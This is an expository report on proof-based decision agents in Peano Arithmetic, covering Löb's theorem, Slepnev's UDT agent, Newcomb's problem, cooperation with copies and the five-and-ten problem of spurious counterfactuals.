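# Proof-based agents: choosing actions by searching for proofs in Peano Arithmetic

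## What arithmetic can and cannot prove about programs and proofs

A proof-based agent is a program that chooses an action by searching for formal proofs about what each of its possible actions leads to. Decision theorists study such programs because they make a puzzle about choice precise. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, pose the puzzle for a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure's source code already determines the one action it will select. But to choose well, it must compare that action with the others, so it must work out what "would happen" if it did something that, as a matter of logic, it does not do. A 2010 post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, expresses the same puzzle in code. A world function calls an agent function and returns a utility. The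 agent can read the source code of both, so nothing is uncertain, and its task is to make the world return the highest utility possible.

Newcomb's problem is the usual test case. A player faces two boxes, one of which certainly holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 into the other if she foresaw that the player would take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty. The player may take the second box or both. A 2011 post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, turns the story into a program in which the prediction is simply an extra call to the player. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the proposal to choose by asking what follows from one's decision algorithm giving a certain output, wherever that algorithm runs.) With A for the agent and U for the world program, the code amounts to this:

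```
U():
    second_box = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                               # the choice
        return second_box
    return second_box + 1000
```

Both calls run the same program, so they return the same value, and only two payoffs are possible: if A = 1 then U = 1,000,000, and if A = 2 then U = 1,000. Anyone can derive these two conditionals from the text of U without knowing how A works. A proof-based agent searches for proofs of such conditionals, usually in Peano Arithmetic, so its successes and failures depend mostly on what that theory can prove.

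### Programs and proofs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication. It also has induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Induction consists of infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a mechanical procedure can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

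This vocabulary has no symbols for programs or proofs, but Kurt Gödel found a way to represent them with numbers. He gave each symbol a number, and from these built a number for every formula and every sequence of formulas, so that one can convert mechanically between expressions and numbers. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A machine can check whether a sequence is a proof, and under the code this check becomes a calculation. PA therefore has a formula Prf(n, m) that is true exactly when n is the code of a PA proof of the sentence with code m. For any two particular numbers, PA proves Prf(n, m) if it is true and proves its negation if it is false. The statement that PA proves p can then be written in arithmetic as "there is a number n such that Prf(n, ⌜p⌝)", where ⌜p⌝ is the code of p. This sentence is abbreviated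 □p.

Programs can be encoded in arithmetic the same way. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, recalls the standard fact that for every computable function f there is a formula relating inputs to outputs such that, for each particular input x, PA proves that f(x) is the only output. An expression like "A = 1" is shorthand for an arithmetical sentence built from such a formula. When an ordinary program halts, PA can prove what it returned, because the complete record of the computation is finite and can itself be coded as a number.

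The agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its source code has to refer to itself. Arithmetic allows this through the diagonal lemma, which states that for every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝). To construct ψ, let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ with one free variable and returns the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence obtained by substituting θ's code for its free variable. This function is computable, so PA can express it. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). Then ψ amounts to F(e(⌜β⌝)), and e(⌜β⌝) is the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ.

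The counterpart for programs is Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets one write a program that obtains its own full source code and computes with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls both techniques "quining". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on a reading of ψ as a sentence about itself. The lemma supplies a provable equivalence, which guarantees the same truth value but not the same meaning. The proofs below need only the equivalence.

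### What an oracle adds

A program can search for a proof of p in PA by checking every possible proof in turn. The search ends if p has a proof and runs forever otherwise. If PA is consistent, no program can correctly decide for every sentence whether PA proves it. Suppose one could. Then PA would have a formula T such that PA proves T(⌜p⌝) for every theorem p and ¬T(⌜p⌝) for every non-theorem. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬T(⌜G⌝). If G is a theorem, PA proves both T(⌜G⌝) and ¬T(⌜G⌝), so PA is inconsistent. If G is not a theorem, PA proves ¬T(⌜G⌝) and therefore proves G, which is a contradiction.

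Much of the theory sets this obstacle aside by giving the agent a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses a device that answers whether any given program ever stops, but only to check whether a search for a proof would stop. Nobody can build either device. Soares and Fallenstein accept the idealisation because they want to define what it means to choose the best action, which does not require an agent that can be run.

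PA can still express facts about programs that consult an oracle. As *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains, arithmetic has a formula for "this oracle program halts and returns x", built much like the one for ordinary programs, and a line of code that checks whether PA proves p becomes □p. For example, if a program's instruction is "if PA proves p, return 1; otherwise return 2", PA proves that its output is 1 if and only if □p. But PA may no longer be able to prove what the program returns, because an ordinary computation leaves a finite record for PA to verify, while an oracle's "no" means that an endless search found nothing, which leaves no such record.

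### Implication from a false premise

The conditional in "A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000" is material implication, written p → q. It is false only when p is true and q is false, and it requires no connection between the two. It is equivalent to "not p, or q", so if PA proves ¬p, it also proves p → q for every sentence q. This is known as the principle of explosion.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem A is the one-line program "return 2". PA proves A ≠ 1 by tracing that line. PA therefore proves both "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" and "A = 1 → U = 0". These two theorems do not contradict each other, because together they imply only that A is not 1.

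Ordinary hypothetical reasoning seems to work differently. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. People can describe how Internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, and their description would seem just as good after someone proved that P and NP differ. In formal logic, the refuted premise would imply both that description and its opposite.

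### The derivability conditions and Löb's theorem

Three facts about the box carry most of the arguments about proof-based agents. Martin Löb gave them their now standard form in 1955, and they hold for all sentences p and q:

- D1: if PA proves p, then PA proves □p.
- D2: PA proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- D3: PA proves □p → □□p.

D1 holds because any proof of p has a code n. PA can verify Prf(n, ⌜p⌝) by calculation, which proves that such a number exists. D2 holds because a proof of p → q followed by a proof of p becomes a proof of q when q is added as the last line, and PA can prove that this always works. D3 is harder to prove because it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* says this takes about a dozen pages of tedious detail.

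D1 and D3 are special cases of more general facts about sentences of the form "this search succeeds", meaning that some number has a property a machine can check. If such a sentence s is true, the search stops at a particular number, and PA proves that this number has the property, so PA proves s. By D1, PA then also proves □s. PA also proves the conditional s → □s for each sentence s of this form. D3 is the case where s is □p, "the search for a proof of p succeeds".

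Sentences of the form "this search never succeeds" can be true without being provable in PA. PA can prove that the search fails at 0, at 1, at 2 and so on, but may still have no single finite proof that covers all numbers. D1 also does not justify p → □p for arbitrary p, because it applies only to sentences that PA has proved, not to sentences assumed partway through an argument.

Löb's theorem came from a question Leon Henkin raised in 1952. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Löb showed that it does. This follows from a more general result, that if PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the general statement to an anonymous referee of his paper, who turned out to be Henkin.

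For the proof, assume that PA proves □p → p. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula "if PA proves x, then p", yields a sentence ψ with the equivalence in the first line. PA then proves each of the following:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → p), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → p), from the left-to-right half of line 1, by D1 and then D2.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
5. □ψ → □p, from lines 3 and 4.
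6. □ψ → p, from line 5 and the assumption □p → p.
7. ψ, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □ψ, from line 7 by D1.
9. p, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 6, and the earlier lines hold for any p. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares the argument to Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces truth, which PA has no formula for, with provability. This turns the paradox into a theorem that requires the assumption.

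The converse is immediate, since if PA proves p, it also proves "if q, then p" for every sentence q. Hence PA proves "if p is provable, then p" for exactly those sentences p that it already proves. Most people expect otherwise, as Critch illustrates with the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable in PA, then it is true", PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, even though that conditional seems safe to assert without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. The argument doesn't depend on the choice of conjecture, so it would also work for a false one.

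An agent that searches for proofs about its own behaviour easily runs into this theorem, because its code often makes a sentence true if PA proves that sentence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley where much of this work began, was interested in the theorem for a similar reason. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire says the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

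PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□p → p) → □p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes the system with this formula as its central axiom. As *A primer on provability logic* explains, researchers on proof-based agents calculate in that system partly because its fixed-point theorem solves self-referential definitions in which the self-reference occurs only inside boxes.

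### The second incompleteness theorem

Let ⊥ stand for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses that PA is consistent. "Not q" is logically equivalent to "if q, then ⊥", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of p. By that theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove that it is, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The online discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* gives an arithmetic example of the same step. "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", and Löb's theorem applies to the second version.

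If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that a given sentence is unprovable in PA, even when it refutes that sentence. This limit matters more to an agent than the famous case, PA's inability to prove its own consistency, and it follows from that case. A contradiction implies every sentence, so by D1 and D2 PA proves □⊥ → □q for any q. If PA could prove ¬□q for even one q, it could therefore prove ¬□⊥, which states its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues give the example of DefectBot, a program that defects against everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects). PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that "DefectBot cooperates" is unprovable in PA.

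The simplest program this affects, C, has an oracle and the single instruction "if PA proves ⊥, return 1; otherwise return 2". Assuming that PA is consistent, C returns 2. But "C = 2" is equivalent in PA to ¬□⊥, so PA does not prove it. PA does not prove "C = 1" either, since that would mean proving □⊥, which is false. So PA rules out neither output, even though C is deterministic.

### Consistent theories that prove falsehoods

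The claim that PA does not prove □⊥ assumes more than the consistency of PA. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, since contradictions are not true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. An example is PA with □⊥ added as an axiom. If this theory were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. So the theory is consistent, but it is unsound because its new axiom asserts that PA has a proof of a contradiction, and no such proof exists.

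Results about proof-based agents often need PA to be sound, not just consistent. If PA proves □p, soundness guarantees that □p is true, which means that PA proves p. Consistency alone would not guarantee this. If a theory proves that a program does not return 1, but the program does return 1, the theory is unsound. It may still be consistent, because it may have no proof of what the program returns. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* originally used "inconsistent" at such a point, and its author changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected. Nearly everyone grants that PA is sound, since its axioms are plainly true of the natural numbers, but by Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove even the restricted claim "if PA proves p, then p" for every sentence p.

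The false axiom □⊥ can be added to PA without contradiction. By Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from the incompleteness theorems), every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. So some structure satisfies every axiom of PA and also □⊥. This structure contains an element c for which Prf(c, ⌜⊥⌝) holds. PA proves ¬Prf(0, ⌜⊥⌝), ¬Prf(1, ⌜⊥⌝) and so on for each ordinary number, so c is not an ordinary number. It is an extra element, larger than all the ordinary numbers, that the axioms do not rule out. Logicians call a structure with such elements a nonstandard model. The element c does not encode a real proof, because every real proof is finite and has an ordinary number as its code.

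The completeness theorem also means that PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence holds in every model of PA. To show that PA does not prove a sentence, it is enough to find one model where the sentence fails. In a model where □⊥ holds, □q holds for every q, since PA proves □⊥ → □q. In such a model, a program that queries a provability oracle therefore behaves as though the oracle returned "yes" to every query. The program C returns 2 in the ordinary numbers and 1 in such a model.

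Adding consistency as an axiom rules these models out. Let PA+0 be PA, and let PA+(n+1) be PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. PA+1 is then PA with the axiom ¬□⊥. Unlike PA, it proves that C returns 2 and that no PA proof shows DefectBot cooperating. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes ¬□⊥, which means proving □⊥, so the new axiom is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. In general, PA+n is PA with the single axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ is the box applied n times. One axiom is enough because, by D3, each of these axioms implies the earlier ones.

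If PA is sound, so is every theory in this sequence, and the second incompleteness theorem applies to each, so each is strictly stronger than the one before. If C's instruction is changed to "if PA proves □⊥, return 1; otherwise return 2", the program still returns 2. PA+2 can prove this, but PA+1 no longer can.

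## How a proof-based agent chooses

Vladimir Slepnev described a simple agent of this kind in August 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "A = a implies U = u", and then takes the action for which it found the highest u.

Slepnev's agent is based on UDT, which Wei Dai had proposed a year earlier in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai considers a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code S and must choose an output Y. If S returns Y, every program that calls S receives Y. The choice also affects any program that never calls S but calls a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same output as S. Dai had no method for working out these consequences and relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Slepnev's agent uses proof search instead.

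Slepnev also credits Vladimir Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which Nesov explained a few weeks later in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). A control problem normally has a variable for the controller to set, but the world program U takes no parameters, and its code alone determines what it returns. Nesov answers that the agent usually cannot infer whether a sentence like "A = 1" is true, but it can make the sentence true by returning 1. Whatever "A = 1" implies about U then becomes true as well.

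Slepnev's earlier post, *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), describes two programs that read each other's source code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof, within a very large length limit, that both return the same value. Unlike those programs, the August version compares payoffs, so it can handle any world program about which it can prove enough.

### The 2010 algorithm on Newcomb's problem

With N for the length limit, the agent looks like this:

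```
A():
    best_action, best_u = default, -infinity
    for each PA proof of length at most N:
        if it proves "A() = a → U() = u" and u > best_u:
            best_action, best_u = a, u
    return best_action
```

The search always ends because there are only finitely many proofs of length at most N. Searching for proofs about U also avoids the infinite loop that would occur if A ran U, since U would call A, which would run U again. The search may find no proof of the right form, and in the discussion of the post Slepnev suggests that the agent could then return a random action or zero. He also accepts that the method is completely impractical, since listing every proof up to a useful length would take far too long even for a toy problem.

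In Newcomb's problem, PA proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000 from the text of U alone. Suppose N is large enough for the search to reach both proofs. If the search finds no other payoffs, the agent returns 1, takes only one box and gets the million.

But one of the two premises, A = 1 or A = 2, is false, and a false premise implies everything. The search might therefore also find a proof of A = 2 → U = 5,000,000, and the agent would then take both boxes. Slepnev argues that this can't happen because the agent would make A = 2 true by acting on that proof. Suppose the agent did return 2. It must have found a proof of A = 2 → U = u for some u of at least 1,000,000, because it had already found that much for action 1. But U would return 1,000. Since the agent's search is finite, PA can prove both A = 2 and U = 1,000 from the complete record of the run. Together with the theorem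 the agent acted on, A = 2 also gives U = u, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, the agent returns 1.

This also explains why the agent finds only one payoff for the action it rejects. A reader's comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* spells out the steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the search finds two payoffs for taking both boxes, say A = 2 → U = 1,000 and A = 2 → U = 2,000.
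2. U cannot return two different values, so PA proves that A = 2 leads to a contradiction. That is a proof of A ≠ 2.
3. From A ≠ 2, PA proves A = 2 → U = u for every u, including 5,000,000.
4. This last proof is only slightly longer than the earlier ones. If N leaves room for it, the search finds it too.
5. The agent actually takes action 1, so a consistent PA proves only the true payoff for that action, which is 1,000,000. Action 2 now has the higher figure, and the agent returns 2.
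6. PA has proved A ≠ 2, yet it can also verify that A returns 2. So PA is inconsistent.

The agent therefore compares two descriptions of the world, one of which is logically impossible, without deriving a contradiction. Nesov calls the pair of conditionals a "moral argument" for taking one box. One of the conditionals is true only because its premise is false, but the agent has no proof of which one.

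### What the argument assumes

The argument requires PA to be consistent and N to be at least a few lines longer than the ordinary proofs, which derive the payoffs directly from the world program. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) points out that a long computation in one branch of U lengthens the ordinary proof about that branch. A misleading proof in favour of another action can still be short, because it doesn't have to work through the branch. If N falls between the two lengths, the search finds only the misleading proof.

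The agent can do well in general only if U depends solely on the action that A returns. A world program that inspected A's source code, or timed how long A took, could single out A and penalise it whatever action it returned, so no agent does well in every world of that sort.

PA proves A ≠ 2, because the agent is a program that halts. Any such proof must be longer than N or at most a few lines shorter, since the agent would otherwise have extended it into a proof of A = 2 → U = 5,000,000 and returned 2. The agent can treat taking both boxes as an open possibility because its search stops before reaching a proof that rules it out.

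### Why the agent cannot use the argument itself

To prove that it will return 1, an agent that has found both conditionals must also prove that the rest of the search will not produce a higher payoff for action 2. The argument above derived this from the consistency of PA, but by the second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency. A proof in PA could instead check each remaining proof individually, but it would be too long to fit within N.

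Finding the proof some other way would not help the agent either. If it found a proof of A = 1 with a few lines to spare, it could derive A ≠ 2, and from that prove that taking both boxes yields 5,000,000. It would then take both boxes. A reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* observed that an agent that proves early enough what its action will be takes a different one. People outside the agent can predict its action without this difficulty because they can assume that PA is consistent, and their conclusions do not affect the agent's search.

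The guarantee covers only the action taken. For the rejected action, A = 2 → U = 1,000 and A = 2 → U = 5,000,000 are both true, because A is not 2, but only the first has a proof within the limit. In another reader's example, U returns 1,000 if A = 1 and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent has no proof search and relies on a module that estimates how likely conditionals are. The module assigns 99 percent to "A = 1 implies U = 1" and to "A = 2 implies U = 5", so the agent returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got by returning 1. Both conditionals are true, so the module's high estimates were accurate. A sufficiently long proof search would have found A = 1 → U = 1,000. An agent's conditionals therefore have to be provable as well as true, and the search has to be thorough.

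### Trying the best outcome first

The limit on proof length is the least satisfying part of the design. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev calls it a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program. If the limit is simply dropped, an agent that stops at the first payoff it finds for each action may settle on a payoff that is provable only because PA proves the agent does not take that action. It can then take 5 when 10 is available, which is known as the five-and-ten problem.

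Soares and Fallenstein replace the limit with an oracle and fix the order of the search. Their agent tries outcomes from best to worst and stops at the first one that some action provably leads to. In this report's notation, their procedure is:

```
choose(U, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o":
                return a
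    return the first action on the list
```

The procedure takes two descriptions as input, one of the world and one of the agent whose options it evaluates. To get an agent that evaluates its own options, let A be the program that returns choose(U, A). Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, even though its definition refers to itself.

Soares and Fallenstein run the proof-based agent on a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both players cooperate (C), each gets 2. If both defect (D), each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that considers only what its action physically causes would conclude that it should defect. It assumes the copy cooperates with some fixed probability p, so cooperating is worth 2p on average and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Many decision theorists accept this conclusion. Soares and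 Fallenstein reject it because the two players run the same program and cannot act differently from each other.

The best-outcome-first agent starts with outcome 3. The copy makes the same choice as the agent, so the payoff is 2 if A = C and 1 if A = D. Neither action leads to 3, so the agent moves on to outcome 2. PA proves A = C → U = 2, so the agent cooperates.

This run assumes that PA proves neither A = C → U = 3 nor A = D → U = 3. PA would prove one of these if it could prove that the agent does not take the corresponding action, but the order of the search rules this out. Suppose PA proved A ≠ a for some action a. PA would then prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list, and the agent would stop during its first pass. If the agent returned a, PA would have proved something false. If it returned another action b that provably leads to the best outcome, that outcome would actually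 occur, which is impossible in the dilemma because 3 requires the two copies to act differently. So PA proves neither A ≠ C nor A ≠ D, and the only payoffs it proves are the ones that the rules of the game give. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, compares starting the search with the best outcome to the chicken rule, an explicit instruction to take any action that PA proves the agent does not take.

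Soares and Fallenstein attribute the result to the consistency of PA, but with an oracle the argument needs PA to be sound. For example, suppose the agent asks its oracle about proofs in the theory from the previous section, PA plus the false axiom □⊥, and considers C before D. The theory is consistent, but it proves that it is inconsistent, and hence that it proves everything. It therefore proves that the agent's first query, whether C leads to 3, gets the answer "yes", and so that the agent returns C. This means it also proves A ≠ D, and hence A = D → U = 3. Because the theory is consistent and proves that the payoff is 2, the real oracle answers "no" to the first query. It answers "yes" to the second, so the agent defects and gets 1. Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids this problem because its search leaves a finite record, which can be verified even in a theory with false axioms.

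### Copies that nobody has pointed out

Proof search seems excessive for a world program as transparent as the one for Newcomb's problem. An agent could instead replace each call to A in the text of U with the constant 1, run the result, do the same with the constant 2, and pick whichever gives more. Readers of Slepnev's post raised this alternative, which works equally well for such worlds.

It fails once a copy of the agent is harder to recognise. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov changes the world so that the predictor runs a program B, which always gives the same output as A but may look nothing like it:

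```
U():
    second_box = 1000000 if B() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                               # the choice
        return second_box
    return second_box + 1000
```

Replacing the visible call to A with constants leaves B unchanged. If B returns 1, taking one box appears to yield 1,000,000 and taking both 1,001,000. If B returns 2, the payoffs appear to be 0 and 1,000. Taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 in either case, so an agent that reasons this way takes both, as B predicted, and gets 1,000. A proof-based agent can do better if PA has a proof, within reach of the search, that A and B return the same value. PA then derives the same two conditionals as before, and the agent takes one box.

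Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, or even that it has any. A proof about what U returns if A = 1 must account for every part of U that depends on A's output, however the programmer wrote that part. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a bonus of searching for proofs. To use a graph of which computations depend on which, someone would first have to identify the copies, including any written in another programming language or deliberately obscured.

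The copy may even exist only in someone else's prediction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a researcher who has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The researcher can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million, and the system can stop it only by paying the researcher $100 million. The cautious researcher releases the virus only after working out from the code that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a system that considers only what its payment causes will pay, and the researcher will predict this.

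The best-outcome-first agent here chooses between policies, which are rules for what to do given what it observes. The policies are Pay and Refuse, and the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The agent first looks for a proof that one of the policies leads to 0. If A = Pay, the researcher foresees the payment and releases the virus. The outcome is then −100, so there is no proof that Pay leads to 0. If A = Refuse, the researcher foresees the refusal and never releases the virus, so the outcome is 0. PA can prove this from a description of how the researcher makes the prediction, so the agent returns Refuse.

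In both examples the agent chooses its action by finding a proof, so it needs a proof to exist. If the world contains real randomness, there may be no proof that an action leads to any particular outcome, and the procedure may reach its last line, which returns an arbitrary action. The same can happen in a deterministic world if PA is too weak to prove what an action leads to.

### Evaluating a program that always returns Low

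The procedure gives the wrong answer for some agents, although Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of the best action available to an agent, which should be correct for any agent it is given. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, A is the program "return Low", and the procedure checks Med before High. At outcome 3, it checks whether PA proves A = Med → U = 3. PA proves A ≠ Med because A's only line returns Low, so PA also proves the conditional. The procedure therefore returns Med as the best action available to A, although High has a higher payoff.

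When the procedure evaluates itself, a proof of A ≠ Med would cause it to return an action that provably leads to the best outcome, and the earlier argument applies. In this case, its answer has no effect on A, which returns Low regardless, so nothing prevents the proof. Slepnev gave a similar warning in 2010, writing that his method explained how an agent could reason about its own options, but that an agent that applied it to a different agent would fail badly.

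The failure doesn't depend on A being as simple as "return Low", which arguably has no options and so no right answer to get wrong. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would qualify. The same failure occurs with Slepnev's 2010 agent, given a generous length limit, in the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. That agent finds that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. Its search is finite, so PA can trace the whole run and prove A ≠ D. When the best-outcome-first procedure evaluates this agent, it finds no proof that cooperating leads to 3, but it does find one that defecting leads to 3. It therefore returns D, recommending defection to an agent that had correctly chosen to cooperate.

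## How a proof about its own action can mislead the agent

The best-outcome-first agent's search order protects it, because any action that PA refuted would appear to lead to the best outcome. With a different order, a refuted action may appear to lead to a bad outcome. The agent then avoids that action, so the refutation stays true. An agent can therefore reject the better of two options because of a theorem that is true only because the agent rejects it.

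### The five-and-ten problem as a program

The simplest case is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, for an agent that cares only about money. Let A = 5 mean that the agent takes the $5 bill and A = 10 that it takes the $10 bill. The world program returns whatever the agent picks:

```
U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    if A() == 10: return 10
```

Benson-Tilsen studies an agent that has a provability oracle and, for each action, a list of possible payoffs in the order in which it tries them:

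```
A():
    for each action a in (5, 10):
        for each payoff u in order[a]:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = u":
                found[a] = u
                go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest found[a]    # ties go to 10
```

PA proves A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10 from the text of U, so the search ends for both actions. If the agent finds these two payoffs, it takes the $10 bill. But it stops at the first payoff it can prove for each action. Slepnev's 2010 agent did not have this weakness because it kept the highest payoff it found, so a proof of A = 10 → U = 0 could not have displaced the payoff of 10.

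A proof about its own action can mislead this agent. If PA proves A ≠ 10, it also proves A = 10 → U = 0, and the agent may try U = 0 before U = 10. A provable conditional that holds only because PA refutes its premise is called a spurious counterfactual. Benson-Tilsen describes the truth of such a statement as an accident, since it doesn't result from any relationship between U and agents that take that action.

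### The derivation, line by line

The lines below, from Benson-Tilsen's report, show how PA could prove A ≠ 10 about an agent that was supposed to take the larger bill. PA proves each line if the agent tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. Stars mark the lines that depend on this search order.

1. A = 5 → U = 5, from the text of U.
2. □(A = 5 → U = 5), from line 1 by D1.
3. (∗) The agent finds a payoff of 5 for the $5 bill.
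4. □(A = 5) → □(A = 5), which is trivial.
5. □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10), because the agent returns only one value.
6. □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0), because a refuted premise implies everything.
7. (∗) □(A = 5) → the agent finds a payoff of 0 for the $10 bill.
8. □(A = 5) → A = 5, from lines 3 and 7, because 5 is more than 0.
9. A = 5, from line 8 by Löb's theorem.

PA is sound, so the agent really does take the $5 bill.

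Lines 4 to 8 establish only that if PA proves that the agent takes the $5 bill, then the agent takes it. Ordinarily, that conditional would tell us nothing about what the agent does. But by Löb's theorem, if PA proves the conditional, it also proves that the agent takes the bill. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that PA itself must prove the conditional, and that it isn't enough for people to believe it from outside. PA can prove it here because it follows from the agent's source code. This apparently circular reasoning can also be useful, since it lets two programs that read each other's code cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of results of this kind.

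### Why the order of the search matters

The starred lines go from "a proof exists" to "the agent acts on this proof". For line 3, PA must be able to prove that the agent does not settle on another payoff first. This follows from the agent's code, because 5 is the first payoff on the list for the $5 bill, and by line 2 the oracle answers "yes". Line 7 works the same way for the $10 bill. If the agent tried 10 before 0, it would find the ordinary proof of A = 10 → U = 10 and stop there, so line 7 would fail.

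The derivation cannot work for every order. Exchanging 5 and 10 throughout, while keeping the false payoff at 0, turns the same nine lines into a proof that the agent takes the $10 bill. If both versions worked for one agent, PA would prove both A = 5 and A = 10 and would be inconsistent. They require incompatible lists, since the original works only if the agent tries 5 before 0 for the $5 bill, and the exchanged version requires the reverse. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge is dangerous, because an agent that can prove in what order it would find its proofs may reason wrongly about some of its actions.

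The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the whole argument on the grounds that a proof can exist without being the one the agent finds first. If an agent searches the proofs of PA one at a time and acts on the first comparison of the two bills that it proves, it cannot conclude that a provable comparison will determine its action, because a proof with the opposite result might come earlier. To rule this out, it would have to prove that no provable statement has a shorter disproof, which PA cannot prove in general. The argument does work if the agent instead searches for a proof of one specific statement, that the $5 bill yields 5 and the $10 bill yields 0. The post considers this result uninteresting, since the programmer has ruled out any response to evidence in favour of the $10 bill.

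This criticism is right about informal versions of the argument, and the stars in the derivation mark the same gap. But the agent with the two lists fits neither description. It looks for payoffs for both bills, compares them fairly and takes the bill with the higher payoff, yet it still takes the $5 bill if the lists start with the wrong numbers.

### Which orders mislead the agent

Benson-Tilsen proves a theorem showing exactly which numbers are wrong, assuming that U depends only on the agent's action and that PA proves the true payoff of every action. Let f5 and f10 be the first payoffs the agent tries for the $5 and $10 bills.

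Nothing further down the lists makes any difference. As with Slepnev's 2010 agent, if PA proves a false payoff for an action as well as the true one, it proves every payoff for that action, including the first on the list, where the agent stops. So for each action the agent finds either the first payoff on the list or the true one, and PA can prove this.

For two actions, the theorem implies that the agent takes the worse one exactly when the first payoff it tries for the better action is below both the true payoff and the first payoff tried for the worse action. In the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to 10, the agent wrongly takes 5 exactly when f10 is below both 5 and f5. Three pairs of starting values illustrate the rule:

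| f5 | f10 | Payoff found for the $5 bill | Payoff found for the $10 bill | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

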